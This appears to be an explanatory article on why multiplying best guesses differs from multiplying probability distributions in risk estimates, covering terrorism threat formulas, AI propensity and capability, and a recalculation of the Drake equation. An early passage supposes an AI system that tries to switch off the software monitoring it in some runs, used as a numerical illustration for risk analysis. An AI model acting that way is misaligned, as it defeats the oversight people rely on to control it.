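# Multiplying best guesses and multiplying probability distributions in capability-times-intent risk estimates

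## What is multiplied, and what a best guess leaves out

A threat product is a risk estimate that multiplies factors such as an adversary's capability, its intent and its number of opportunities to act. Defence and counter-terrorism analysts have long used threat products, and AI researchers now use them to estimate how often people will misuse an AI system, or how often a system will do harm that nobody requested. Analysts usually multiply one best guess for each factor. They can instead multiply probability distributions, which describe the range of possible values for each factor and how probable each part of the range is. The two methods can agree, but they sometimes differ by orders of magnitude, most famously in the Drake equation for the number of civilisations in the galaxy.

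The formula "threat = capability × intent" seems to come from the Cold War. In *The origin of threat assessment*, Greenhough traces it to a 1958 paper by J. David Singer, where it read "Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability x Estimated Intent". Singer was discussing disarmament, and his formula implies that if either factor is zero, so is the perceived threat. The later adage dropped the word "estimated", which had reminded readers that both inputs are uncertain.

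### A human case and an AI case

For a human group, the two factors are its will to carry out an attack and its ability to do so. RAND, an American research organisation, in its monograph *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, counts people or organisations as a threat only when they have both. Its formula for risk is:

Risk = P(attack occurs) × P(damage | attack occurs) × E(damage | attack occurs and causes damage)

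The vertical bar means "given that", and E stands for the expected, or mean, amount. Suppose a group has a 20 percent chance of attempting a car-bomb attack on a hotel within a year, 30 percent of such attempts would succeed, and a success injures 50 people on average. The expected harm is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 50, or 3 injuries a year. RAND calls the middle term vulnerability because it takes the target's side, since the same bomb is more likely to do serious damage at a hotel than at a fortified base. From the attacker's side, the term is capability, the probability that an actor succeeds at a harmful act if it attempts it. Intent is how likely, or how often, a human actor makes the attempt. Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis*, use the same structure with a yearly rate of attack instead of a probability. Some versions have more factors. For example,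 *Terrorist Threat Analysis* (2009) multiplies capability and intent by the adversary's authority to engage the target.

For an AI system, the counterpart of intent is propensity, which is how often the system attempts the harmful act in given conditions. The term implies nothing about what the system wants. Suppose an AI system working inside company networks tries to switch off the software that monitors it in 1 run out of 100,000, and one attempt in ten succeeds. A million runs would then produce an average of 10 attempts and 1 success. A test of capability alone would not measure how often the system makes the attempt, which is why *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats propensity as necessary for judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm.

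AI misuse is a mixed case, since a person supplies the intent and the AI system adds to the capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) models each path of attack as the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. The number of attempts combines intent and opportunity. For an attack with several stages, the paper splits the probability of success into the probability that each stage succeeds given that all the earlier stages did.

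### When multiplication makes sense

Each factor has to be a probability, a rate or an amount, so that the units work out. For example, multiplying runs by attempts per run and by successes per attempt gives successes. Capability also has to be conditional on an attempt. Suppose an intelligence service watches 100 groups, of which 10 attempt an attack in a given year and 4 succeed. Intent is 10 in 100 and capability is 4 in 10, so the product is 4 in 100, which matches the share of groups that succeeded. If an analyst instead uses that share as the capability and multiplies it by intent, the result is 4 in 1,000. This is too low because it accounts twice for the groups that never tried.

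Using the ability of a typical group among the 100 is also unsafe. Groups that go ahead are probably the ones that expect to succeed, so the success rate among real attempts may well be higher. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found threat × vulnerability × consequence inadequate as a calculation tool for terrorism, partly because of this kind of dependence. Its committee accepted that analysts could, in principle, estimate conditional distributions that capture the dependence and multiply those. Feedback is harder to handle. If extra guards make one port difficult to attack, the group may choose another, and a single multiplication cannot represent that reaction.

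Published measurements of AI capability do not always meet the condition either. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines capabilities as what a system can do under ideal conditions, with enough resources and its best performance drawn out, and propensities as what it tends to do in real deployment. A success rate measured under ideal conditions is probably too high for a system that makes its attempt unaided on a monitored network, so an analyst would have to adjust it before multiplying. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures propensities such as risk aversion and finds that they also affect how well a system performs. A system that is too reckless or too cautious can fail at a task within its capabilities. The two factors are therefore not fully separate, but multiplying them is still valid if the success rate comes from attempts by the system in question, with its propensities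 as they are.

Scores do not meet the condition at all. Many organisations rate intent and capability from 1 to 5 and multiply the ratings, but the ratings only show order. A 4 is higher than a 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as much. Suppose each step on both scales represents a factor of ten. A group rated 5 for intent and 1 for capability then poses the same threat as a group rated 3 for both, because its intent is a hundred times greater and its capability a hundred times smaller. Yet multiplying the ratings gives the first group a score of 5 and the second a score of 9.

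*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example from earlier work by Cox and colleagues. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably get the top rating for frequency, but the one-ounce spill would be rated negligible in severity, so the weekly leak would rank as the higher risk. Yet five ounces an hour is 840 ounces a week, or 52.5 pounds, more than five times what the weekly leak spills.

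Changes in a score are no easier to interpret. The National Research Council committee saw a presentation in which an index of regional vulnerability went from 52.48 to 68.78 after hypothetical security improvements, which the presenters called "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee could not tell whether expected losses, casualties, or something else had fallen by 31 percent. It also noted that an error of 20 percent in each score could reverse their order.

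### Mean, median and most likely value

Even with proper probabilities and rates, "best guess" is ambiguous. A best guess is a point estimate, one number that stands for an uncertain quantity, and there are several ways to choose it. Suppose that an analyst is unsure how many attacks a year a group attempts, and holds these beliefs about the rate:

| Attempts per year | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
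| 3 | 30% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 50 | 10% |

The most likely value, or mode, is 1. The median is 3, because the true rate has at least a 50 percent chance of being 3 or less and at least a 50 percent chance of being 3 or more. The mean weights each value by its probability, which gives 0.4 + 0.9 + 2 + 5, or 8.3. More than half of the mean comes from the one-in-ten chance of 50 attempts. A distribution has a heavy tail when extreme values are likely enough to dominate the mean or other results, as 50 does here.

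A plug-in result is the product of point estimates. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the plug-in result is 0.1, 0.3 or 0.83 successes a year, depending on which kind of best guess the analyst uses. RAND has criticized policy analysis for often relying on best estimates that have a high probability of being wrong, which gives the final figure misplaced precision. In the table, even the most likely value has a 60 percent chance of being wrong. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) likewise lists treating uncertain quantities as known among the simplifications that may be inappropriate.

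### An unknown rate and plain chance

The spread in the table comes from uncertainty about the rate. Chance variation is separate and would remain even if the analyst knew the rate exactly. If independent attempts occurred at a known rate of 3 a year, about one year in twenty would have none and about one in twelve would have six or more. Over ten years, the total would usually be between 20 and 40, because good and bad years offset each other. This averaging does not correct an error in the rate, so the ten-year total might be near 10 or near 500 if the analyst does not know the rate.

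Risk analysts call chance variation aleatory uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. The National Research Council illustrates the difference with floods. A river's flow naturally varies from year to year, and the frequency of large floods is uncertain because the records cover a century at most. The Council accepts reporting this as either a frequency with bounds that reflect the lack of knowledge or a single distribution that merges both kinds of uncertainty. It notes that even in mature fields, the range of uncertainty is often a factor of 3 to 10 or more. Threat estimates are likely to be more uncertain. Ayyub and colleagues describe uncertainty about an adversary's intentions as "largely epistemic" and regard threat as less certain than the other parts of a security risk, vulnerability and consequences. Better intelligence could in principle reduce this uncertainty,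 but defenders often do not even know who the adversary is.

### A distribution over a probability

Capability and propensity are probabilities, so a distribution over one of them is a probability of a probability. The inner probability is a frequency, the share of attempts that would succeed if the system made very many under the same conditions. The outer probability describes how strongly the evidence supports each possible share. One analyst might be certain that a system succeeds in exactly half of its attempts, while another thinks it equally likely that the system always succeeds or never does. Both would give even odds on the first attempt. After watching it, the first analyst would still give even odds on the next attempt, but the second would be sure of the outcome.

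Analysts do not often write down a whole distribution. The estimation prompt in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for instance, has a format in which the answer for a success probability is one final value with a minimum and a maximum. This gives more information than a point estimate, but it does not specify how the probability is distributed between the minimum and the maximum. The choice of distribution matters a great deal for quantities that span several orders of magnitude.

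Suppose that a propensity lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000. A uniform distribution, which gives intervals of equal length equal probability, would put 90 percent of the probability above 1 in 100,000, because 90 percent of the range lies there. Someone who does not know the order of magnitude has no grounds for favoring the high values this way. A log-uniform distribution gives each order of magnitude the same probability, here a quarter to each of the four. Its graph is flat between two sharp edges on a logarithmic axis, where each factor of ten takes up the same space. On an ordinary axis, the graph is highest at the low end and falls toward the high end.

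A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a normal bell curve. The distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic axis but has a long right tail on an ordinary one. With a median of 1 in 1,000 and a standard deviation of one factor of ten, about 68 percent of the probability lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. A lognormal suits an analyst who has a central guess and thinks it is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor. But it has no upper limit, so the analyst must cut it off at 1 when using it for a probability.

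### The running example

A hypothetical company expects to run an AI system 10 million times over some period. In any run, the system may attempt a certain harmful act, and the attempt may succeed. A successful attempt counts as an incident.

| Factor | What the analyst believes |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | 10 million, known |
| Propensity per run | log-uniform from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10,000 |
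| Capability, given an attempt | log-uniform from 0.01 to 1 |

The average number of incidents over the 10 million runs is 0.001 with both factors at their lowest values and 1,000 with both at their highest. For any fixed pair of values the runs are independent, so the actual count varies around its average only by chance. The analyst's uncertainties about propensity and capability are also independent, so learning the value of one factor would not change the analyst's beliefs about the other. Real estimates often lack this independence, because two estimates that rest on the same data, expert or assumption tend to err together. Analysts call this state-of-knowledge correlation.

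Propagating uncertainty means computing the distribution of the product from the distributions of its factors. In a case as simple as this one, this can be done by hand. For longer products, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each factor from its distribution, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results approximate the distribution of the product.

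An analyst can put four questions to the example, and they do not have the same answer or even the same kind of answer:

1. What is the expected number of incidents? This is the mean, the quantity that RAND and Anterola and colleagues use to define risk.
2. What is the median number of incidents, the middle of the distribution?
3. What is the chance of at least one incident? For an act with catastrophic consequences, one may be all that matters.
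4. What is the chance that the number of incidents exceeds a limit, say 100? The National Academies describe risk in this form as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of exceeding it within a stated period. In the example the 10 million runs take the place of the period.

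## Means, medians and the chance of at least one event

Multiplying means gives the correct mean of a product whenever the factors are independent. For two independent factors x and y, the probability of a pair of values is the probability of one times the probability of the other, so the sum that gives the mean splits into two separate sums:

E(x × y) = Σ Σ x y P(x) P(y) = [Σ x P(x)] × [Σ y P(y)] = E(x) × E(y)

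This holds for distributions of any shape, if the means are finite. *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables* (Bohrnstedt and Goldberger, 1969) gives the general version, in which the mean of the product is E(x) × E(y) plus the covariance of x and y. If high values of one factor tend to go with high values of the other, the covariance is positive and the product of the means is too low.

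Multiplying the means of two independent factors gives the mean of their product, but the same is not always true of medians or most likely values. Suppose the group's yearly number of attempts might be 1, 3, 10 or 50, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Suppose also that the average number of people injured per attempt has the same distribution and is independent of the number of attempts. The product of the two is the number of injuries a year.

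| Point estimate | Value for each factor | Plug-in result | Correct value for the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.3 | 68.9 | 68.9 |
| Median | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Most likely value | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The most likely product is 3 because it can occur in two ways, 1 × 3 or 3 × 1, with a total probability of 24 percent. A product of 1 requires both factors to be 1, which has a probability of 16 percent. The median is 10 because the product has a 49 percent chance of being 9 or less and a 65 percent chance of being 10 or less.

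If the factors are independent and lognormal, the median of their product equals the product of their medians. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, each of which follows a bell curve centered on the logarithm of that factor's median. Their sum follows a wider bell curve whose center is the sum of those centers, and adding the logarithms of the medians is equivalent to multiplying the medians. The medians also multiply for any other independent factors whose distributions are symmetrical on a logarithmic axis, including log-uniform ones.

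No general rule gives the most likely value of a product from the most likely values of its factors. Those values multiply if the factors are independent lognormals, but not if they are log-uniform. The most likely value also depends on the choice of axis. For example, a log-uniform distribution has a peak on an ordinary axis but is flat on a logarithmic one.

Medians also cause errors when an analyst adds up several threats. Lewis (1985), in *Medians and Means in Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, points out that nuclear analysts usually describe accident probabilities by their medians, and that adding these medians across accident sequences is incorrect. The same applies to adding them across many reactors. Two independent groups like the one above each have a median of 3 attempts a year, but the median of their total is 11, not 6. Their means add up correctly, to 16.6.

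### How far the mean lies above the median

For a lognormal distribution, the relation is exact:

mean = median × exp(σ²/2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The mean is the sum of each value times its probability. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying the bell curve by the value at each point gives another bell curve of the same width, shifted to the right by σ². The area under this new curve is the mean, which equals the median times exp(σ²/2).

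Analysts usually express their uncertainty as a range rather than as σ. A 90 percent range extends 1.645 standard deviations to either side of the center. If it runs from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, σ is ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40, and the mean is exp(0.98), or about 2.7, times the median. If it runs from a hundredth of the median to a hundred times the median, σ doubles. The formula squares σ, so the exponent quadruples and the mean is about 50 times the median.

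| 90% range either side of the median | σ | Mean ÷ median | Median ÷ most likely value | Chance that the true value exceeds the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.67 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 37% |
| 10 times | 1.40 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 24% |
| 100 times | 2.80 | 50 | 2,500 | 8% |

Two analysts could therefore agree on the whole distribution and still give best guesses that differ by a factor of 50, if one reports the median and the other the mean. Neither would be mistaken, but the true value would have only an 8 percent chance of exceeding the mean.

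A probability can't exceed 1, so the analyst has to cut the distribution off there. The formula then no longer applies, and the analyst has to calculate the mean from the part of the distribution below 1. Without the cut, a capability estimate with a median of 0.1 and a range extending a factor of 100 either side would have a mean of 5.

When independent lognormals multiply, their values of σ² add. If two factors each have a 90 percent range from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, their product has a mean 7.1 times its median and a 90 percent range from about 1/26 of the median to 26 times the median. Multiplying the ends of the two ranges would give a range from a hundredth of the median to a hundred times the median, which is too wide because both factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme.

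With narrow distributions, the choice between mean and median hardly matters. In *Evaluating Risk from Acts of Terrorism with Belief and Fuzzy Sets*, Darby works through a random hazard such as an earthquake before turning to deliberate attacks. The mean frequency is 1 in 1,000 per year, the mean probability that the building fails is 0.03, and the mean number of deaths is 4,000. The product of these means is 0.12 deaths a year. Simulating the whole distribution gives a median of 0.10 and a 5 percent chance that the figure is above 0.27. In Darby's example, the standard deviations of the frequency and the failure probability are only about a third of their means, whereas the propensity in the running example spans four orders of magnitude.

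### Solving the running example

The hypothetical company runs its AI system N = 10 million times. For a given capability c and propensity p, the average number of incidents is N × c × p. The median capability is 0.1 and the median propensity is 1 in a million, which gives 10,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.000001 = 1 incident. This is the correct median for the average number of incidents because both factors are log-uniform, and therefore symmetric on a log scale.

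The mean of a log-uniform distribution between a and b is (b − a)/ln(b/a). For capability, this is 0.99/4.605, or 0.215. For propensity, it is 0.00009999/9.210, or 1.09 in 100,000. Multiplying the two means together, and then by 10 million runs, gives 23.3 expected incidents.

Multiplying the most likely values does not even give the most likely product. On a linear scale, each factor's probability density is highest at its lowest value. Those values, 0.01 and 1 in 100 million, give an estimate of 0.001 incidents. The product's density peaks at e times that figure, or 0.0027, which is still hundreds of times below the median.

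Capability is equally likely to lie in either of its two orders of magnitude, and propensity in any of its four, which makes eight combinations with a probability of 1/8 each. Within each combination, the average number of incidents is equally likely to fall in either of two neighboring orders of magnitude. For example, if capability is between 0.1 and 1 and propensity is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, the average is between 10 and 1,000, with an equal chance of being above or below 100. Each half has a probability of 1/16, and adding these up for each order of magnitude gives the probabilities in the second column below.

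| Average number of incidents, N × c × p | Probability | Chance of at least one incident within this range | Contribution to the overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 6.25% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 18.75% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.1 to 1 | 25% | 30% | 7.6% |
| 1 to 10 | 25% | 90% | 22.6% |
| 10 to 100 | 18.75% | almost 100% | 18.75% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 6.25% | almost 100% | 6.25% |

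The bottom row shows that the chance of more than 100 incidents is about 6 percent, which answers one of the four questions about the example. Allowing for chance variation in the actual count barely changes this figure. The cases in this row also contribute about two-thirds of the mean of 23.3, and the true average has only about a one-in-six chance of being higher than that mean.

### The chance of at least one incident

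For known values of c and p, one run passes without an incident with probability 1 − c × p. All N runs pass without an incident with probability (1 − c × p)^N, which is almost exactly exp(−N × c × p) when c × p is small. Darby uses the same exponential form for terrorist attacks, where an attack with frequency f occurs at least once during a time T with probability 1 − exp(−f × T). He warns against treating a yearly frequency as the probability of an attack that year. A frequency can exceed 1, as with 10 attacks a year, and is close to the probability only when it is far below 1.

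The analyst does not know c and p, so the next step is to average over their distributions:

P(at least one incident) = 1 − E[exp(−N × c × p)]

The last column of the table above shows this averaging one range at a time, and its entries add up to a 56 percent chance of at least one incident. That leaves a 44 percent chance of none. If the analyst instead puts the two means into the formula, the result is 1 − exp(−23.3), which leaves about a 1 in 14 billion chance of no incident. The expected number of incidents is correct, but treating it as a known rate raises the estimated chance of at least one incident from 56 percent to almost 100 percent.

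Jensen's inequality shows that this error always goes in the same direction. It concerns convex functions. As the textbook page *Jensen's Inequality* defines them, these are functions for which a straight line between any two points on the graph lies above the graph. For any convex function g, the mean of g(x) is at least as large as g applied to the mean of x. The function exp(−x) is convex, so

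E[exp(−N × c × p)] ≥ exp(−E[N × c × p])

The left side is the true chance of no incident, and the right side is the plug-in result. Using the means therefore understates the chance of no incident and overstates the chance of at least one. Suppose the analyst thought it equally likely that the system never makes the attempt or that it causes an average of 46.6 incidents. The mean would still be 23.3, but the chance of at least one incident would be 50 percent, because incidents after the first raise the mean without raising the chance of at least one.

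Misra, Singh and Harner (2003) prove the same result in *Stochastic comparisons of Poisson and binomial random variables with their mixtures*, in connection with a problem in ecology. An ecologist counting the species on a patch of rock may save time by examining only a quarter of the material. The ecologist can mix the whole sample and take a quarter of its volume, or divide the patch into four and pick one part at random. Both methods have the same expected count, but in the second the average depends on which part the ecologist picks. This gives the count a larger variance and lowers the chance of finding at least one member of a rare species. The proof covers any distribution of the unknown average, as well as a fixed number of trials with an unknown probability of success.

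The size of the error depends on the number of runs. With 1,000 runs, even the highest values of both factors would give an average of only 0.1 incidents. The formula is close to a straight line in that range, so the means and the full distribution both give about a 0.23 percent chance of at least one incident. With 100,000 runs, the means give 21 percent and the full distribution gives 11.5 percent.

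Medians can overestimate or underestimate the chance of at least one incident. In the original example, they give 1 − exp(−1), or 63 percent, which is a little above the correct 56 percent. With 100,000 runs, they give 1 percent, while the full distribution gives 11.5 percent. The two figures in the original example happen to be close because of the number of runs, so they don't show that medians are a good way to estimate this chance.

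### One run compared with many

The chance of an incident on a single run is the mean of c × p, which is 2.33 in a million. Once the analyst knows that mean, the width of the distributions makes no difference to the chance. Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, argues that logical consistency requires using the mean and rejects the suggestion of using the median instead. In the example, the median of c × p is 1 in 10 million, which would understate the chance of an incident by a factor of 23.

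With more than one run, the probability of incidents depends on more than the mean of c × p, because the runs share the same unknown capability and propensity. The chance of an incident in both of two runs is the mean of (c × p)², which here is 10.8 times the square of the mean. If the first run produces an incident, the analyst should raise the probability for the second from 2.3 to 25 in a million. The incident is evidence about the rate, just as a single attempt was for the analyst who thought a system might succeed always or never. Howard gives a numerical example from nuclear power, where the failure of one plant can substantially raise the probability an analyst should assign to the failure of a second.

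The near certainty calculated from the means would be correct if the runs did not share a single capability and propensity. Suppose the company spread its 10 million runs over 10 million unrelated systems, each with its own capability and propensity drawn independently from the same distributions. Every run would then have an independent 2.33 in a million chance of an incident, and the chance of at least one incident would be almost 100 percent. With ten unrelated systems running a million times each, the chance would be 98 percent, compared with 56 percent for one system. The expected number of incidents is 23.3 in all three cases.

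The chance of at least one incident depends on what the runs have in common. Ten million runs of one model give many opportunities for an incident but only one draw from the analyst's probability distribution for the model's propensity. If that propensity is very low, it is very low in every run.

### The variance of a product

Goodman (1961), in *A Note on the Exact Variance of Products*, gives a formula for the spread of a product with any number of independent factors. It uses the variance of each factor divided by the square of its mean, which he calls G. If M is the product of the means, then

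variance of the product = M² × [(1 + G₁)(1 + G₂)…(1 + Gₖ) − 1]

The rule for means also applies to the squares of independent factors, so the mean square of the product is the product of the factors' mean squares. Each factor's mean square is its squared mean times 1 + G. Subtracting M² from the mean square of the product gives the product's variance.

In Darby's earthquake example, G is 0.09 for the frequency, 0.111 for the failure probability and 0.1875 for the number of deaths. Adding 1 to each and multiplying the results gives 1.09 × 1.111 × 1.1875 = 1.438. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.438, so the standard deviation is 0.12 × √0.438, or 0.079 deaths a year.

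In the running example, G is 1.35 for capability and 3.61 for propensity. Multiplying 2.35 by 4.61 gives 10.8, the same ratio as for two incidents in two runs. The standard deviation of the average number of incidents is 23.3 × √9.82, or about 73. Bohrnstedt and Goldberger write the two-factor formula in a way that shows where the spread comes from:

V(xy) = E(x)² V(y) + E(y)² V(x) + V(x) V(y)

They also show that it holds whenever the mean and variance of one factor do not depend on the value of the other, which is a weaker condition than full independence. The last term is negligible when both factors have narrow distributions, but here it accounts for about half of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be 52 instead of 73.

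Chance variation raises the standard deviation of the incident count only from 73.1 to 73.3, because the variance of the count is the variance of its unknown average plus the mean. If the rate were known to be exactly 23.3, the standard deviation of the count would be 4.8. Even the correct figure, 73.3, is a poor guide to the likely range, because it measures the size of the spread but not its shape. One standard deviation below the mean would be about −50 incidents, which is impossible.

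### The errors of each point estimate

A point estimate leaves out the uncertainty about the rate, so a plug-in result includes only chance variation. Plug-in results are therefore particularly unreliable for estimating the chance of exceeding a limit. For a limit of 100 incidents, plugging in the means gives a probability of practically zero, but the correct figure is about 6 percent. For a limit of 10, it gives more than 99 percent, but the correct figure is about 25 percent. The table below compares each plug-in result with the full distribution for the original 10 million runs.

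| Question | Full distribution | Using means | Using medians | Using most likely values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of incidents | 23.3 | 23.3, correct for any independent factors | 1, too low by a factor of 23 | 0.001, too low by a factor of 23,000 |
| Median number of incidents | 1 | 23.3, too high by a factor of 23 | 1, correct because both factors are symmetrical on a logarithmic axis | 0.001, too low by a factor of 1,000 |
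| Chance of at least one incident | 56% | Almost 100%, never too low for independent factors | 63%, too high here but too low with fewer runs | 0.1%, far too low |
| Chance of more than 100 incidents | 6% | Practically 0, but too high for lower limits such as 10 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

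## The Drake equation recalculated with distributions

Treating a mean as if it were a known rate also lies behind a famous puzzle in astronomy. In 1961 the radio astronomer Frank Drake proposed a formula for N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

N = R\* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R\* is the number of stars that form each year. The next factors are the fraction of stars with planets (fp), the number of habitable planets around each such star (ne), the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins (fl), the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves (fi), and the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable (fc). L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. If one detectable civilisation arises every 100 years and each lasts 10,000 years, an average of 100 exist at any time. N is this average count here, whereas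 in the running example it stood for the number of opportunities.

Most people who fill in the equation get a large N, but nobody has found any sign of another civilisation. *SSC Journal Club* (2018), a blog essay, points out that a civilisation that arose millions of years ago would have had ample time to colonise the galaxy. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 where everybody was.

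In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord traced the paradox to the use of point estimates for factors that are uncertain by many orders of magnitude.

### Nine unknown factors

The argument starts with a toy model of a galaxy with 100 billion stars, where the chance that any one star hosts a civilisation is the product of nine factors. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so its mean is 0.1. Multiplying the nine means gives a chance of 1 in a billion per star, or 100 civilisations in the galaxy. If 100 were a known average, the chance of an empty galaxy would be exp(−100), or 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

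Sandberg and colleagues then drew the nine factors at random many times, and the galaxy came out empty 21.45 percent of the time. The mean was still 100, because the factors are independent. The chance of an empty galaxy rose only because the exponential was averaged over the distribution instead of applied to the mean, which gives a higher value by Jensen's inequality.

The galaxy is so often empty because each factor can be at most twice its mean but can be an arbitrarily small fraction of it. Each factor has a 10 percent chance of being below 0.02, a fifth of its mean, so at least one of the nine is that low with probability 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61 percent. The median of N is about 9, and N has only an 18 percent chance of exceeding its mean of 100. Goodman's formula, with G equal to 1/3 for each factor, gives N a standard deviation of 100 × √[(4/3)⁹ − 1], or about 350 civilisations.

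### Published guesses and the authors' own ranges

The paper uses two sets of inputs for the real equation. For the first, Sandberg and colleagues collected published estimates of each factor. They drew one estimate at random for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The resulting distribution for N has a mean in the tens of millions of civilisations and a median of about 100, with about a 30 percent chance that N is below 1.

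Sandberg says in his summary that some authors choose values that lead to about one civilisation per galaxy, while others choose values that make N roughly equal to L. Drawing each factor separately breaks up these combinations. Sandberg concedes that the published ranges are too narrow and probably too optimistic, since sceptics write fewer papers on the topic. He considers it conservative to use them, because wider ranges would make an empty galaxy more likely. The result describes the spread of opinion among people who have studied the question, which may differ a good deal from what the evidence supports.

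The second set is the authors' own ranges. Every factor except fl has a log-uniform distribution, so the medians and means below follow from the formulas already given.

| Factor | Range | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| R\*, stars formed per year | 1 to 100 | 10 | 21.5 |
| fp, fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| ne, habitable planets per such star | 0.1 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
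| fl, fraction of those with life | almost 0 to almost 1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| fi, fraction of those with intelligence | 0.001 to 1 | 0.032 | 0.145 |
| fc, fraction of those that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.215 |
| L, years of detectability | 100 to 10 billion | 1 million | 543 million |

The paper reports a mean of 27 million civilisations, a median of 0.32, and a 52 percent chance that N is below 1. Multiplying the means in the table gives about 28 million, so the simulation was not needed to estimate the mean. Multiplying the medians gives 2,000, which is thousands of times the reported median. The product of the medians matches the median of the product when every factor's distribution is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, but the distribution for fl is far from symmetrical.

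The paper treats "N below 1" as meaning that we are alone, but an average of 0.5 civilisations still leaves a 39 percent chance of at least one. The difference matters little when the distribution is wide. In the toy model, N is below 1 in 24.6 percent of cases and the galaxy is empty in 21.45 percent.

### The origin of life

Sandberg and colleagues did not put a range on fl directly. They modelled the origin of life as a chance event that happens at some rate λ per unit of volume and time, in a suitable volume V over a time t. The expected number of origins on a planet is λVt, and life begins at least once with probability

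fl = 1 − exp(−λVt)

In his summary, Sandberg explains why λVt is so uncertain. The available time, t, could vary by three orders of magnitude. The volume, V, could vary by more than 20 orders of magnitude, since life might need an ocean or only a pocket of brine in an ice floe. The rate, λ, could vary by more than 100 orders of magnitude, because life might start easily in almost any warm pool, or the first replicator might have required a long sequence of parts to fall into the right order by accident.

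In the main version of the model, λVt has a lognormal distribution with a median of 1 and a σ of 50. The middle half runs from about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 4 × 10¹⁴, and the middle 90 percent covers about 71 orders of magnitude. Almost all of that range is far above or below 1, so fl is nearly always close to 1 or 0, with only about a 5 percent chance of falling between 1 and 99 percent.

This makes the main result easy to check. In half of the cases, nearly every habitable planet has life, and the other factors put N below 1 about 10 percent of the time. In the other half, life is usually so rare that N is below 1 about 87 percent of the time. The average is 48 percent. Lonnie Chrisman and colleagues at Lumina, which makes decision-analysis software, got the same figure when they rebuilt the model. They examined the original code but could not explain why the published figure was 52 percent.

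Lumina also built a second version described in the paper, in which λ, V and t each have a log-uniform distribution. Using the medians here errs in the opposite direction, giving an N of about 10⁻⁶⁶, which practically rules out other civilisations. The full distribution gives a 16 percent chance that N is at least 1 and has a mean of 8.9 million.

Uncertainty about life's origin alone can create a large chance that the galaxy is empty. When Sandberg and colleagues set the other factors to their most optimistic values, N was still below 1 in 41 percent of cases. That figure seems too high for the lognormal version. The optimistic values multiply to 10¹², so N is below 1 only if fl is below 10⁻¹², and a lognormal with a σ of 50 puts about 29 percent of its probability there. The published figures may mix the two versions, as Lumina suspected, but 29 percent is still a large chance.

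A reader asked Lumina about the Virgo supercluster, which the reader put at 2,000 galaxies. If every habitable planet has life, the chance that N is below 1 falls from 10 percent for our galaxy to 0.05 percent for the supercluster. With the lognormal fl, it falls only from 48 to 38 percent, because every galaxy has the same chemistry. If life almost never starts here, it almost never starts in the others. Similarly, the company's 10 million runs of one AI system share a single propensity.

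### Updating on an empty sky

Those figures do not yet account for our failure to detect another civilisation. Under Bayes' rule, the analyst multiplies the prior probability of each N by the chance of seeing nobody if that N were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose civilisations are spread at random through the galaxy and we could detect any within a region that makes up a share s of it. The chance of seeing nobody is then exp(−N × s). This is tiny if N is very large and close to 1 if N is small, so the update nearly rules out very large values of N and hardly changes the relative probabilities of small ones.

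How far this moves the result depends on what the absence of a sighting rules out. Sandberg's summary gives these figures:

| What the analyst takes into account | Chance that N is below 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 52% |
| No civilisation among about 1,000 stars examined | 53% |
| No civilisation within 18 parsecs (59 light years) | 57% |
| No galaxy that a civilisation has visibly re-engineered | 66% |
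| No sign that anyone has settled our galaxy | 99.6% |

The paper therefore puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 percent. The top of that range depends on the argument that a civilisation could settle the whole galaxy in a small part of the galaxy's age, even at low speeds, and would then be hard to wipe out. The calculations in the last two rows are also less secure. Lumina could not reproduce the shape of the settlement result, and found that the formula printed for the re-engineered galaxies does not contain N, although a supplement has a version that does.

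The update also changes what the analyst should believe about each factor. The logarithm of N is the sum of the factors' logarithms. If the factors are independent and lognormal, and the analyst learns that the sum is lower than expected, each factor's expected logarithm falls in proportion to its variance:

share of the fall for factor i = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₖ²)

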